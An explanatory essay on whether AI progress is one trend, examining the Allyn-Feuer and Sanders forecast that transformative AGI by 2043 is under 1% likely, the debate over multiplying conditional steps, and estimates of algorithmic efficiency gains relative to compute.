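# Is AI progress one trend? Algorithms, inference cost, learning speed, robots, chips and power

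## Where does the one-trend question come from, and what does it mean?

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has several parts that people can measure separately. Researchers find better methods for building AI systems, companies pay less to run them, systems learn skills from fewer examples, engineers build more capable robots, manufacturers make more chips, and utilities add the power to run those chips. Forecasters disagree about how separate these parts are. If each can stall by itself, more things have to go right at once to produce advanced AI than if the parts are mostly one development.

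The one-trend question comes from an exchange in 2023. That year Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, ran an essay contest that asked, among other things, how likely artificial general intelligence (AGI) was by 2043. The judges' estimates ranged from about 10% to about 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, put the figure at 0.4%. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, a physicist by training, was a research engineer at OpenAI.

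The 0.4% forecast is about price and scale at least as much as intelligence. "AGI" often loosely means a machine about as capable as a person, but the contest used a stricter definition: AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call this "transformative AGI" and interpret the question as requiring such systems to be at work on a large scale by 2043. They set the maximum cost at $25 an hour, which has to cover running the system, a robot body where the job needs one, and a share of the cost of training. That limit is generous, since roughly nine in ten of the world's workers earn less. Even so, an AI that writes well-cited scientific papers fails the test if it needs outsized computing resources, and so does a robot that can do most manual work but costs more than the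 low-paid worker it would replace. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders still expected stunning advances before 2043, and they thought transformative AGI was much more likely later in the century.

### Training, inference and compute

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, the system works through data or practice tasks while a procedure repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the outputs. Inference means running the finished model to answer a question or do a job. A developer pays for a training run once and can spread that cost over every later use, but each new task adds an inference cost.

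Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a system. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOPS, with a capital S, means floating-point operations per second. The quantities are so large that people in the field think in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Five orders of magnitude is a factor of 100,000. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, for example, guess that a human-level system might take 10^30 to 10^35 operations to train and 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second to run.

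Algorithmic progress is a fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, thanks to better methods or better data. If one year's method needs 10^24 operations to reach a certain test score and the next year's needs 10^23, algorithms have improved tenfold. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a chosen base year. A developer with ten times the physical compute and methods five times as efficient has fifty times the effective compute. This measure is convenient, but it treats a better method as equivalent to more chips, which is already a partial answer to the question of whether AI progress is one trend.

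Sample efficiency is a separate measure of how little data or experience a system needs to reach a given level of skill. Poor sample efficiency does little harm where experience can be generated quickly. AlphaZero, a board-game program from the AI company DeepMind, played 44 million games against itself in nine hours. Poor sample efficiency is a bigger problem for a company building self-driving cars, because much of its experience comes from driving on real roads in real time.

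### Ten events and their product

The 0.4% figure comes from multiplying the probabilities of ten events that all have to happen. Each probability is estimated on the assumption that the earlier events have happened. The first five events are technical.

| Technical step | Probability | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | Nobody knows how to build it, but progress is promising and effort is growing |
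| A way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | People learn many skills over years, from feedback on one attempt after another; beating that takes new simulation or parallel methods |
| Inference below $25 an hour | 16% | A brain's worth of calculation on 2023 chips costs about five orders of magnitude too much, and better chips will probably supply no more than two |
| Cheap, good robots | 60% | Robots are far worse than human bodies, but they are improving, and AGI would probably speed this up |
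| Mass production of chips and power | 46% | Easy if AGI needs 100,000 silicon wafers, nearly impossible if it needs a billion |

The other five events are escapes from derailment: by regulation (70%), by delays that AI itself causes (90%), by war (70%), by pandemics (90%) and by severe depressions (95%). The technical steps multiply to about 1.1% and the escapes to about 38%, which together give the 0.4%. So nearly all of the pessimism sits in the technical steps. They divide the chance by more than ninety, while war, regulation and the rest divide it by less than three. Someone who thinks the authors have misjudged how algorithms, learning and inference cost hang together is disputing the part of the estimate that does the work. (Whether multiplying such steps is sound at all is a separate matter; Allyn-Feuer and Sanders insist that each figure already assumes the earlier successes.)

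Some of the steps are connected through the reasoning behind them. For the 60% on algorithms, the authors looked at four problems that had resisted long effort: walking robots, self-driving cars, reading medical scans, and simulating a worm with only 302 neurons. They concluded that something general was missing, and that finding it would involve massive progress in sample efficiency. Sample efficiency also directly affects the next step, learning speed, since a system that needs less practice finishes practising sooner.

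In their account, the two steps are separated by the time it takes to learn. Raising and training a chemist or a lawyer takes twenty to thirty years, and much of that time goes on trying something, seeing the result and trying again. An AI chef refining a soufflé would have to wait for each attempt to bake, and faster chips would not shorten the wait. A machine that learned exactly as well as a person, but started in the 2030s, would still be in training in 2043. The authors saw possible ways round this: realistic simulations, huge collections of recordings of people at work, or many copies practising in parallel and pooling what they learn. They doubted that any of these would work quickly enough across the whole economy.

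Inference cost is the step where one kind of progress most plainly makes up for another. Write F for the operations per second that a human-equivalent system needs, and h for the operations per second that one dollar an hour buys. The running cost in dollars per hour is then

cost = F / h.

According to the paper, h was about 4 × 10^14 in 2023. If F is 10^20 to 10^21, the paper's estimate for the human brain, the cost is between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour. Getting from the higher figure to $25 takes a factor of about 100,000, which can come from any combination of better software and more cost-effective chips. For example, the software could need a thousandth of the brain's calculation and run on chips 100 times as cost-effective, or need a ten-thousandth and run on chips only 10 times as cost-effective.

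Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave chips a 98% chance of improving at least tenfold and a 48% chance of improving at least a hundredfold. For F, they gave equal weight to each of ten bands, running from a hundred-thousandth of a brain or less to 100,000 brains or more. The probabilities of the combinations that come in under the price add up to the 16%. The two also thought it nearly certain (over 99%) that *if* AGI at human cost exists by 2043, the reason will be that it needs far less compute than a brain. That makes the third step largely a second forecast about algorithms. Their largest uncertainty about chips and power is also how much compute an AGI will need.

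### The comment

The paper drew a long discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people interested in large-scale risks debate such forecasts. One commenter wrote that all five technical steps looked closely related. Better algorithms, far more rapid learning, cheaper inference and better robotic control seemed "in some sense to be different facets of a single underlying trend". The commenter treated chip and power production separately, as something that would both contribute to the trend and be boosted by it. The commenter inferred that dividing the problem into less disjoint parts would probably give very different results, but did not propose an alternative division.

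The comment is an impression, offered without measurements, and on robots it covers only control, the software that turns sensor readings into movements. The step in the paper is about cheap, good robots, which also need hands, motors, batteries and factories. The comment could therefore be right about control even if most of the robot problem remained unsolved. It also treats chips and power as part of a loop rather than a facet of the trend, in which more chips improve AI and better AI brings in the money, and perhaps the engineering help, to make more chips.

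Most of the difficulty comes from the words "in some sense". Other people on the forum made related objections that sound alike but are different claims. One held that compute and algorithms largely trade off, so asking whether we have "the algorithms for AGI" means little without saying how much compute is available. Another thought that cheap inference and mass production of chips were strongly correlated, and likely to arrive together or not at all. In a later exchange, a third argued that algorithms good enough for AGI, even expensive ones, would speed up both software and hardware research.

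### Substitution, common cause, co-movement

The claim about trading off is that a larger gain in one factor can make up for a smaller gain in another. For example, a house can stay warm with thick insulation and a small boiler, or with thin insulation and a large boiler, so whether the insulation is "sufficient" by itself doesn't matter. The formula for inference cost allows the same kind of trade-off.

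The claim about research speeding up everywhere is a claim of common cause, meaning that the factors improve because they share inputs. Similarly, when a town grows richer, its tax receipts rise and both its roads and its schools get better. For AI, the shared inputs might be money, researchers, chips or help from AI systems themselves.

Co-movement, the weakest of these claims, holds only that measured gains rise and fall together, whatever the reason. A child's shoe size and vocabulary increase together for a dozen years, although bigger feet don't cause a bigger vocabulary. The pattern is still useful for prediction until something disturbs it, since someone who knows a child's shoe size can make a fair guess at their vocabulary.

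One of these ideas can easily be true while another is false, so evidence for one doesn't count as evidence for all. The town's roads and schools have a common cause, but more asphalt can't make up for a missing mathematics teacher. Chips and electricity are similar. A boom in AI spending raises demand for both, but a data centre full of chips does nothing without power. Economists call such a pair complements, meaning that both are needed and more of one can't replace the other. If the claim about the soufflé is right, compute and real-world practice are also complements for any skill that nobody can simulate.

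Substitutes don't always move together. In a street of equally warm houses, the ones with the best insulation tend to have the smallest boilers, so the two are negatively correlated because each can substitute for the other. Similarly, AI developers who run short of chips may work harder on efficient methods. Algorithms would then advance fastest in the years when hardware stalled, and a forecaster who looked only at correlations would wrongly conclude that the two were unrelated.

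Trends can also share a cause without moving together, because the cause may affect some sooner than others. An investment round can pay for a software experiment within weeks, while a new chip factory funded by the same round opens years later. Measures of software and chip progress might therefore look closely linked over a decade but hardly linked over any two years.

### What would count as evidence

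To test whether one input can substitute for another, researchers can hold performance fixed and measure how much of one replaces a given amount of the other. For example, they can train an older and a newer method at several sizes and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same score. If the newer method needs a tenth of the compute at every size, algorithms and compute trade off over that range. If the saving appears only in very large training runs, a developer without the chips for those runs cannot make up the difference with better algorithms, and a single "effective compute" figure that multiplies algorithmic efficiency by compute hides this. Stronger evidence against substitution would be a level of skill that a system does not reach with any amount of the supposed substitute.

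To test for a common cause, researchers can look for a change in one input that happened for outside reasons, such as a sudden chip shortage or a jump in research funding, and check whether all the factors that are supposed to depend on it respond after plausible delays. Spending records also help, because they show whether the same budgets and people fund and produce, say, both cheaper inference and better robotic control. Evidence that everything rose during a boom is much less informative, because a boom changes most inputs at once.

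Testing for co-movement requires the least theory, but more careful statistics than it usually gets. Any two quantities that grow for ten years will correlate, as a child's shoe size and vocabulary do. A better test is to remove the long-run growth and check whether the two factors grew unusually fast in the same years. A further check is to compare many AI systems at a single date and see whether the models that do best at one kind of task also do best at the others.

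## Does multiplying separate steps understate the chance of advanced AI?

The arithmetic behind the 0.4% forecast is correct. The five technical steps multiply to

0.60 × 0.40 × 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46 ≈ 1.06%,

and the five escapes from derailment to

0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 37.7%.

Multiplying the two results gives 0.4%. None of the ten numbers looks unreasonable alone. Seven are 60% or higher, and the lowest is 16%. Much of the pessimism comes from multiplying so many numbers. If the derailment figures stayed the same, the technical steps would need a geometric mean of about 77%, up from about 40%, for the result to reach 10%.

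Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that a framework with ten factors is "almost fated to produce low odds", and they name two mistakes that would make theirs unfair. They might have estimated each step without supposing that the earlier ones had succeeded, or overlooked other routes to the same result. Critics accused them of both. People often combine the two complaints by objecting that the steps "aren't independent", but the complaints need different answers. Careful conditional probabilities account for correlation between the steps, but not for the possibility that one kind of progress can make up for another.

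### Correlated steps

Suppose advanced AI requires five factors to each pass a threshold, and each has a 50% chance of doing so. If the factors are independent, the probability that all five pass is 1/32, or about 3%. If they always pass or fail together, the probability is 1/2.

Most real cases lie between those two, so this example uses a correlation of 0.5 between every pair. We can model it by drawing six independent numbers from the same bell curve. One number stands for how hard AI is in general, and the other five stand for how far people get on each of five factors. A factor passes if its margin, which is its number minus the difficulty, is above zero. Any two margins correlate at 0.5, because half of the variation in each comes from the shared difficulty. All five factors pass only if the difficulty is the smallest of the six numbers, and since each number is equally likely to be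 the smallest, the chance is 1/6, or about 17%. A forecaster who multiplied five halves would get 1/32, or about 3%, which is less than a fifth of the correct chance.

The authors' defence is that they did not do this. The chance that several events all happen is always equal to

P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × …

however closely the events are connected. In the example, the first factor passes with probability 1/2. Its success is a sign that the general difficulty is low, so the second passes with probability 2/3, and the rest with 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6. The product of these five fractions is 1/6, which is the right answer. Correlation is therefore no argument against multiplying, as long as the forecaster multiplies the right numbers.

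Allyn-Feuer and Sanders maintain that their numbers are the right ones because each is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. When a reader objected that cheap inference and mass production of chips were strongly correlated, they agreed, and replied that an unconditional figure for chip production would have been far below their 46%. Conditioning can also lower a figure. They expect AGI to make war and regulation more likely, so success at earlier steps reduces the chance of avoiding those obstacles.

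There is also a limit to how far a mistake about correlation alone could lower the forecast, because several events can't all happen more often than the rarest of them. If the five technical figures had been unconditional and the steps as tightly linked as possible, the chance of passing all five would be 16%, and the whole forecast would be about 6%. That is fifteen times the published number but still below 10%, the bottom of the contest judges' range.

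Sanders and his co-author may not have conditioned as thoroughly as they meant to. For severe depressions they started from about 0.5% a year, or roughly 10% over twenty years, which looks like an ordinary historical rate. A critic pointed out that in a world on its way to transformative AGI, AI systems would be doing a good share of the economy's work well before 2043, so a collapse should be much less likely than usual. The war estimate depends heavily on Taiwan, where one company makes nearly all advanced AI chips, but the war step comes after a step in which the world has enormously expanded chip production, presumably in other places too. Sanders called this a great criticism and conceded that he and his co-author might have anchored on the present distribution of factories. Neither correction would change the forecast much, since removing all five derailments would only raise it to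 1.06%.

A similar problem in the technical steps matters more. The authors cite the slow progress of self-driving cars as evidence that some general algorithm is missing, and again as evidence that learning from real-world feedback takes a long time. Their estimate of the brain's computing power suggests a third explanation, that the computers in the cars were far too weak. On that estimate, driving like a person takes at least 10^18 operations per second, even if it uses just 1% of the brain. A critic put the computers in existing cars at around 10^14. Any one of these explanations might be enough to account for the slow progress, so it should not count in full against several steps. And once a forecaster assumes that someone has found the missing algorithm, the failures of cars without it are weak evidence about how quickly a system with it would learn.

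Sanders thought the argument was excellent but resisted changing his estimate. Self-driving cars in 2023 took longer to learn than people do, and they coped badly with heavy snow, unusual signs and unmapped roads. He suspected that fixing these weaknesses might require several more orders of magnitude of compute. This is a reasonable defence of the compute estimate, but it doesn't address the repeated use of the evidence.

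The timing of each step also matters. "Algorithms by 2043" covers discoveries in both 2028 and 2042, which leave very different amounts of time for the remaining steps. Sanders agreed that the learning step depends heavily on the date. If AGI existed in 2023, he said, slow learning would not block it, but AGI in 2038 would have only about four years to learn nearly every job. A correct conditional probability has to average over all the possible dates, weighted by their likelihood, which is easy in a spreadsheet but hard to do by intuition. Sanders said in hindsight that the paper should have spent some pages on how quickly the compute needed for AGI would fall.

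### One gain in place of another

Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), raised an objection that would hold even if every conditional probability were correct. He compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five normally distributed numbers exceeds its mean as 1/32, on the assumption that each number must exceed its own mean. The right answer is 1/2, and the estimate is too low because a high number can offset a low one. All five numbers are high in only one sixteenth of the cases where the sum is high, so the method misses the other fifteen sixteenths.

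Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer believed no such thing, because they had multiplied conditional probabilities. Christiano answered that conditioning made no difference to his example, and he was right. The five numbers are independent, so each has a 1/2 chance of being high even when the others are known to be high. The product, 1/32, is the probability that all five are high, but the question was about the sum. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves say that the smaller events must be "necessary, and cumulatively sufficient" for the larger one. If they are not necessary, multiplying gives the probability that all of them happen, which can differ from the probability of the larger event.

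How much this matters depends on where in the forecast gains can offset one another. The most obvious place is running cost, where more efficient software can make up for weaker chips. The forecast handles this part correctly because it counts every combination of software and chips that comes in under the price.

Their table shows how much probability a cruder division would have lost. Suppose they had required AGI to run on a thousandth of a brain's calculation or less, which they give a 20% chance, and also required chips to become at least 100 times as cost-effective, which they give a 48% chance. Multiplying the two gives 9.6%, while their combined estimate is 15.6%, which they round to 16%. Most of the six-point difference comes from cases where the software is so efficient that chips only need to improve tenfold. Using two separate hurdles would therefore have lost more than a third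 of the probability in this step.

The chip step also allows for different software outcomes. On the hardware Sanders and Allyn-Feuer imagine for 2038, running enough AI workers to do a tenth of the world's labour might take 300,000 to 30 million silicon wafers, and training might take 20,000 to a billion. Christiano suggested that a forecaster should estimate several quantities and then see whether their product is large enough. Sanders agreed completely and said he and Allyn-Feuer had handled chips this way.

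So the disagreement is about trade-offs between steps, which the method cannot count. Time is one resource the steps share. Suppose a forecaster requires algorithms by 2035, training within four years of that, and factories within another four. If the algorithms arrive in 2030, training takes eight years and the factories take four, everything is ready in 2042, but training misses its four-year limit. If the algorithms arrive in 2037 and the other two stages take two and three years, everything is also ready in 2042, but the algorithms miss their 2035 limit. Both cases meet the overall deadline, which limits only the total time. As worded, the paper's learning step sets a similar fixed requirement, that AGIs must learn faster than humans, however early they arrive.

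The steps also share a budget, though this trade-off is smaller. For physical jobs, the forecast divides its $25 an hour into roughly $15 for computation and $10 for a robot body. A body that lasts 20,000 hours can then cost $200,000. If computation fell to $1 an hour, the body could cost $480,000 within the same total. If instead the body cost $20,000, a price that Tesla has suggested for its humanoid robot, the allowance for computation would rise from $15 to $24. Either saving would help, but it would loosen the other limit by only a factor of two or so, while other uncertainties in the forecast span many factors of ten.

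Christiano argued that the quality of the body a robot needs depends on the quality of the AI controlling it. Very capable AI might manage with existing bodies, while weak AI would need bodies far better than human ones. Sanders doubted that existing bodies could do most jobs even with a human-level mind in charge. As evidence, he noted that companies rarely hire people to operate robots remotely, even though plenty of people around the world would gladly do it for $1 an hour. This is good evidence about human-level minds, but Christiano explained that by "powerful" he had meant something beyond that level, and human operators can't test what such a system could do with existing bodies.

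When gains can offset one another, it also becomes hard to say what each step means. Christiano asked what the 60% probability for algorithms referred to. Sanders explained that it covered algorithms capable of learning nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and compute. But the learning step is about time and the inference step is about compute, so this definition already counts both. The inference step then gives half of its probability to systems that need more calculation than a human brain. Even on chips 100 times as cost-effective as those of 2023, such a system would cost something like $30,000 an hour or more. It's hard to see how that fits with "realistic" compute, and a forecaster who had assumed success in the algorithms step would probably give those systems less weight.

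Sanders asked Christiano for his own probabilities for the same ten events. Christiano declined, saying he didn't know what several of the events referred to. Both agreed that their biggest disagreement was over how much AI would speed up its own improvement. Sanders accepted that if this effect were large, his conditional probabilities would look too low and too independent.

### Favourable shocks

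Christiano applied the same reasoning to the derailments. He argued that a war over Taiwan makes AGI harder to build by 2043 but not impossible, and that "these are factors you should be adding up". Sanders replied that the 70% was the chance that no war would delay AGI beyond 2043, not the chance of peace, and that he expected most wars not to cause such a delay. Christiano answered that the figure was then a correction for having thought about war, and that the list could just as well include considerations that bring AGI sooner.

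The commenter who described the technical steps as facets of a single trend turned this point into a calculation. The commenter kept the authors' figures of about 1% for being on track and 38% for avoiding derailment, and added a chance of being "rerailed", meaning that something extreme happens and pushes a lagging world forward. The three examples were an international race to build AGI, an economic boom that floods the field with money, and a superintelligent but expensive AGI that supplies key scientific breakthroughs. If each has a 5% chance of rescuing a world that is off track, at least one of them does so with probability

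1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%.

The authors' estimates put nearly all worlds off track, so the overall forecast also rises to about 14%, more than thirty times the original.

The commenter anticipated the reply that a small push can derail a world much more easily than it can rescue one. If being on track is as unlikely as the authors think, the worlds that make it only just make it, and the others often miss by decades. But with a 1% chance of rescue for each shock, instead of 5%, the forecast is still about 3%, eight times the published number. Sanders conceded that he and Allyn-Feuer had not explicitly given these scenarios any probability, that it was very reasonable to do so, and that doing so leads to much higher numbers.

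The 14% deserves little trust, because the 5% figures are placeholders that the commenter picked to mirror the derailments. A rescue would also have to get a world past *every* step it was failing, and a boom could pay for chip factories years ahead of schedule without making a robot's hands any better. Some of the gain is probably double counted too, because the 0.4% forecast already includes expensive early AGI speeding up the later steps. But the calculation does show that a forecast of 0.4% is very fragile, because anyone making it has to be confident that all the routes left off the list add up to much less than one chance in a hundred.

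### The multiple-stage fallacy

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of argument the "multiple-stage fallacy". Someone lists the stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a reasonable-looking probability, and multiplies them to get a small number. He objects that people can do this to almost any proposition, including ones that turn out to be true. They tend to forget that there may be more than one way to reach a stage, or a way to do without it.

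Underestimating the probability of each stage lowers the final estimate more when there are more stages. Suppose the true conditional probability at each of ten stages is 90%, which gives the outcome a 35% chance. A cautious forecaster who won't go above 80% for anything as uncertain as new technology will arrive at 11%. With only two stages, the same caution would reduce the answer from 81% to 64%. Someone with consistent beliefs gets the same result however finely they divide the path and whatever order they take the stages in, but the cautious forecaster's result falls with each new division. Forecasters can therefore test their estimates by merging some stages, or estimating them in reverse order, and checking whether the total changes.

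One reader proposed asking the AI question in two stages, first whether there will be very strong pressure to develop AGI, and then whether the effort will succeed if there is. The reader thought it hard to justify less than 10% for either. Sanders put the first at 100%, given that companies were already spending billions. His forecast therefore implies a chance of success below 1% despite a huge effort. That figure is harder to accept on its own than as the product of ten moderate-looking numbers. It could still be right, because estimating the ten steps separately may have revealed difficulties that the two-stage question hides.

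Allyn-Feuer and Sanders have a decent answer to the criticism that their framework can only produce low estimates. They used the same ten steps to estimate the chance of transformative AGI by 2100, and got 41%. That requires the steps to average more than 91% each, so they were evidently willing to assign high probabilities when they thought there was enough time. For 2053, Sanders guessed about 3%. Their low figure for 2043 comes from their beliefs about the next twenty years as well as from the number of steps.

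Staged estimates also have a good reputation in business. Another participant in the discussion mentioned conversion funnels, which companies use to estimate how many website visitors will buy something. An analyst estimates the share of visitors who look at a product, the share of those who put it in the basket, and the share of those who pay. The participant said the results are imperfect but much better than a guess at the overall rate, and wanted many more examples before deciding whether the method helps or hurts in general.

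People who analyze sales funnels have three advantages that AI forecasters lack. The stages of a funnel are necessary, since nobody can buy the product without paying. The rates are already conditional, because the analyst counts only the people who reached the previous stage. And thousands of visitors pass through every day, so the analyst soon finds out if an estimate is wrong. A forecaster of AGI has to imagine a world that has already passed several stages, estimate the next rate without any past cases, and wait decades for the result.

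### Where multiplication is appropriate

Some of the steps are still necessary, at least for the contest's target, because its definition includes the price limit. Christiano remarked that cheap human-equivalent AI by itself came close to implying the whole conclusion, since nobody can run such a system for $25 an hour without having found the algorithms for it. This overlap is not a problem if the conditional probabilities are right. A forecaster can estimate the chance of cheap AGI by multiplying the chance of finding the algorithms by the chance that they are cheap to run once found.

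One reader suggested that an AGI could hire people to do physical work for it. Sanders answered that it would be a little silly to call all human work automated if the chief executive were an AGI and everyone else still had to go to work. Under the contest's definition he is surely right, so capable robots are required, although how good and how cheap they must be depends on the AI. Dropping the robot step would raise the forecast only from 0.4% to 0.7%.

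Chips and electricity are the clearest case for multiplication, because they are complements. A more efficient algorithm needs less of both, but once the algorithm has fixed how much computing the world needs, a forecaster can properly multiply the chance of enough chips by the chance of enough power given those chips. Multiplication also suits disasters so severe that any one of them would push AGI past the deadline, such as a full nuclear war. Forecasters should add up milder setbacks as delays, because two years lost to regulation and two to a chip shortage may together push AGI past the deadline even if neither would alone.

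Learning faster than humans is the hardest step to defend as necessary. An early discovery could leave enough time for slow learning, and once one system has learned a skill, developers can copy it to every other machine. AGI does need some algorithm, but how good that algorithm must be depends on the compute available, so "Algorithms for AGI" works poorly as a separate step.

The choice of which outcome to forecast matters at least as much. The contest organisers said their underlying interest was the existential threat from advanced AI. A critic argued that an expensive superhuman system without any robots could pose that threat. The critic therefore dropped the price and robot steps, left the paper's other probabilities unchanged, and got about 4%. Dropping the chip and power step as well gave about 9%.

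## How fast do training algorithms improve, and can the gain be separated from compute?

To treat algorithms and compute together, a forecaster needs to know how much compute a year of improvement in methods replaces. Published estimates range from a factor of 1.1 to a factor of 60. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an algorithm, and some is about whether a single rate exists.

### A scaling law with a clock in it

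A language model first learns by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text, a stage that developers call pre-training. Its loss is a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better. Loss falls in a regular way as training compute grows, and researchers call the resulting curve a scaling law. A simple version that also allows for better methods is

L = E + A × (C × e^(gt))^(−α).

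Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and t is the years since a chosen base year. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. A sets the height of the curve, α sets how quickly the loss falls as compute grows, and g is the rate of algorithmic progress. The product C × e^(gt) is effective compute. A constant loss requires constant effective compute, so the physical compute needed falls by a factor of e^g each year.

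Suppose that every eight months, better methods halve the compute needed to reach a given loss. Over two years, they cut it by a factor of 8. If a developer also uses 16 times as much physical compute, its effective compute grows 128-fold, meaning that the old methods would need 128 times the original compute to reach the same loss. With α = 0.1, the removable part of the loss (L − E) falls to 128^(−0.1), or about 62% of its old value. With the new methods and the original amount of compute, it would fall only to 81%.

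A researcher who fits this formula to data gets a rate of exchange without having tested whether the same rate holds at every scale.

### Estimates from 3× to 60× a year

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate. They fitted scaling laws with a time term to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard bodies of text. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months), a gain of about 2.8× a year (range 1.8× to 5.3×). They also found that growth in physical compute contributed more to performance than better algorithms did.

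The figure for image recognition is similar. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that the compute needed to reach a fixed score on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, halves every nine months. Their interval is wider, from 4 to 25 months.

Predicting text is only a small part of what people want from a language model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore placed models on a single capability scale that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests. They describe a model's position on it as

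capability = k × log(compute) + b,

where b stands for the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from 12 models in three generations of Meta's Llama series, and then followed how b changed over time. Their central estimate is about 6× a year, but the range runs from about 1×, which would mean no progress, to 50×.

The range is so wide because the estimate depends heavily on k, which measures how much scores rise with compute, and 12 related models are not enough to estimate k precisely. As a hypothetical example, suppose that models using the same compute score 3 points higher each year. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 4 points, the yearly gain is worth 10^(3/4), or 5.6× the compute. If it adds only 2 points, the gain is worth 32×, and if it adds 10 points, 2×. The central figure fits other evidence. Tadepalli reports that the same framework attributes 0.30 units of capability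 growth a year to software and 0.27 to compute. If training compute grows by 4.5× a year, that split makes the software gain worth a little over 5×.

The highest figures come from a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. In late 2025, the researcher measured how quickly the training compute needed to match an earlier model's score fell. The data covered models from 2023 to 2025, scored by their average on ten benchmarks. At each score level, the researcher drew a line through the models that successively set new records for low compute. The median slope was a 16× reduction a year and a weighted average was about 60×, though single levels ranged from 2× to about 30,000×.

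A critic objected that the result depended heavily on two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Many people believe their developers used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could beat them with much less compute. When the researcher reran the analysis without these two models, the median stayed at 16× and the average fell only to 44×. The critic then withdrew the claim.

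The worry behind it is still reasonable. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach one of the score levels, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less estimated compute. That difference did not come from a hugely better training method invented that week. A catch-up rate partly reflects how inefficiently the first model used compute, so the critic wanted separate figures for catching up with inefficient leaders and with efficient ones. The researcher and the critic still made similar forecasts. For a DeepSeek model from September 2025, the researcher expected the compute needed to reach its score to fall about 20× within a year, and the critic expected about 13×.

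| Estimate | What stays fixed | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Performance at predicting two standard bodies of text | 2.8× (1.8× to 5.3×) |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Score on ImageNet | 2.5× (1.4× to 8×) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Position on a scale built from many benchmarks | 6× (1× to 50×) |
| MIRI researcher's catch-up rate | Average score on ten benchmarks | 16× to 60× |

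### Why the figures differ

The first row of the table mostly reflects pre-training. Benchmark scores also improve with post-training (the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason at length), better data, and training on material that resembles the tests. The 16× to 60× figure therefore covers more kinds of improvement than the 2.8× figure, including gains from training on test-like material, which most people would not call progress.

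Some of the saving in training compute also comes from shifting compute to inference. The MIRI researcher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2.5-72B and the reasoning model Qwen3-30B-A3B. The reasoning model came out seven and a half months later, used about a tenth of the training compute, and did better on the tests. At that pace, training efficiency would improve around 40× a year. But the reasoning model produces much more text before it answers, so it costs more to run despite being smaller.

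Existing leading models also make catching up easier. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the larger model's compute does not appear in the small model's total. A high catch-up rate shows how little compute developers need to repeat an achievement, which matters a great deal for how fast abilities spread. It is much weaker evidence that anyone could have reached the same result first with that little compute.

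Estimates also depend on which developers' models are in the data. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that algorithmic advances shared by all developers gave a 7.5× gain, over a period in which compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000×. Technology specific to each developer made the compute needed for a given capability differ by up to 61×. At 2.8× a year, a 61× gap equals about four years of progress. A data set with inefficient developers early and efficient ones late could therefore show a steep trend even if no single developer had improved much.

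### Gains that grow with the size of the run

The estimates so far give one rate for training runs of every size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether a single rate is justified. The 2024 estimate implies a gain of about 22,000× between 2012 and 2023, and they tried to account for it invention by invention.

They describe each invention by a function f(C). If the old method uses compute C, the new method reaches the same performance with C / f(C). When f is constant, a single multiplier describes the invention. When f rises with C, the invention is worth more to developers with large compute budgets.

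The first experiments were ablations on a small Transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. In an ablation, a researcher replaces one part of a system with an older version and measures how much worse it performs. A newer activation function (a simple operation inside each layer) made training 1.17× as efficient, and a newer way of encoding word order made it 1.44× as efficient. Moving the step that keeps the network's internal values in a steady range made training 1.87× as efficient, and a better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, made it 1.67× as efficient. The learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of those adjustments over the run, made less than 5% difference.

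The combined effect of these gains was smaller than their product. Multiplying the separate results for four of the changes made since 2017 gave a gain of 3.55×, but when the team undid all four at once, efficiency fell by a factor of only 1.33. When the switch to Transformers from an older design called the LSTM was included, the product was 21.7× and the measured gain was 7.9×. This is probably because the parts of each design suit one another, so putting a single old part into a new system does more harm than that part did in its original system. For the same reason, combining published improvements is likely to overstate the total gain.

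The team then added published estimates for changes it had not tested, including better data and designs that use only part of the network for each word. The total was still below 100×, which left a factor of at least 290 unexplained.

Most of the missing gain appeared when LSTMs and Transformers were compared at a range of sizes. Reducible loss fell with training compute C as C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and C^(−0.093) for Transformers. To match a Transformer's loss, an LSTM therefore needs compute that grows as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.093 / 0.067, or about 1.39. The Transformer's advantage, the ratio of the two, grows as its own compute to the power 0.39, so it becomes about 2.4 times as large with each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute. In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9× at an easy target loss and 29× at a harder one. By contrast, Transformers with and without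 the newer parts improved with scale at nearly the same rate.

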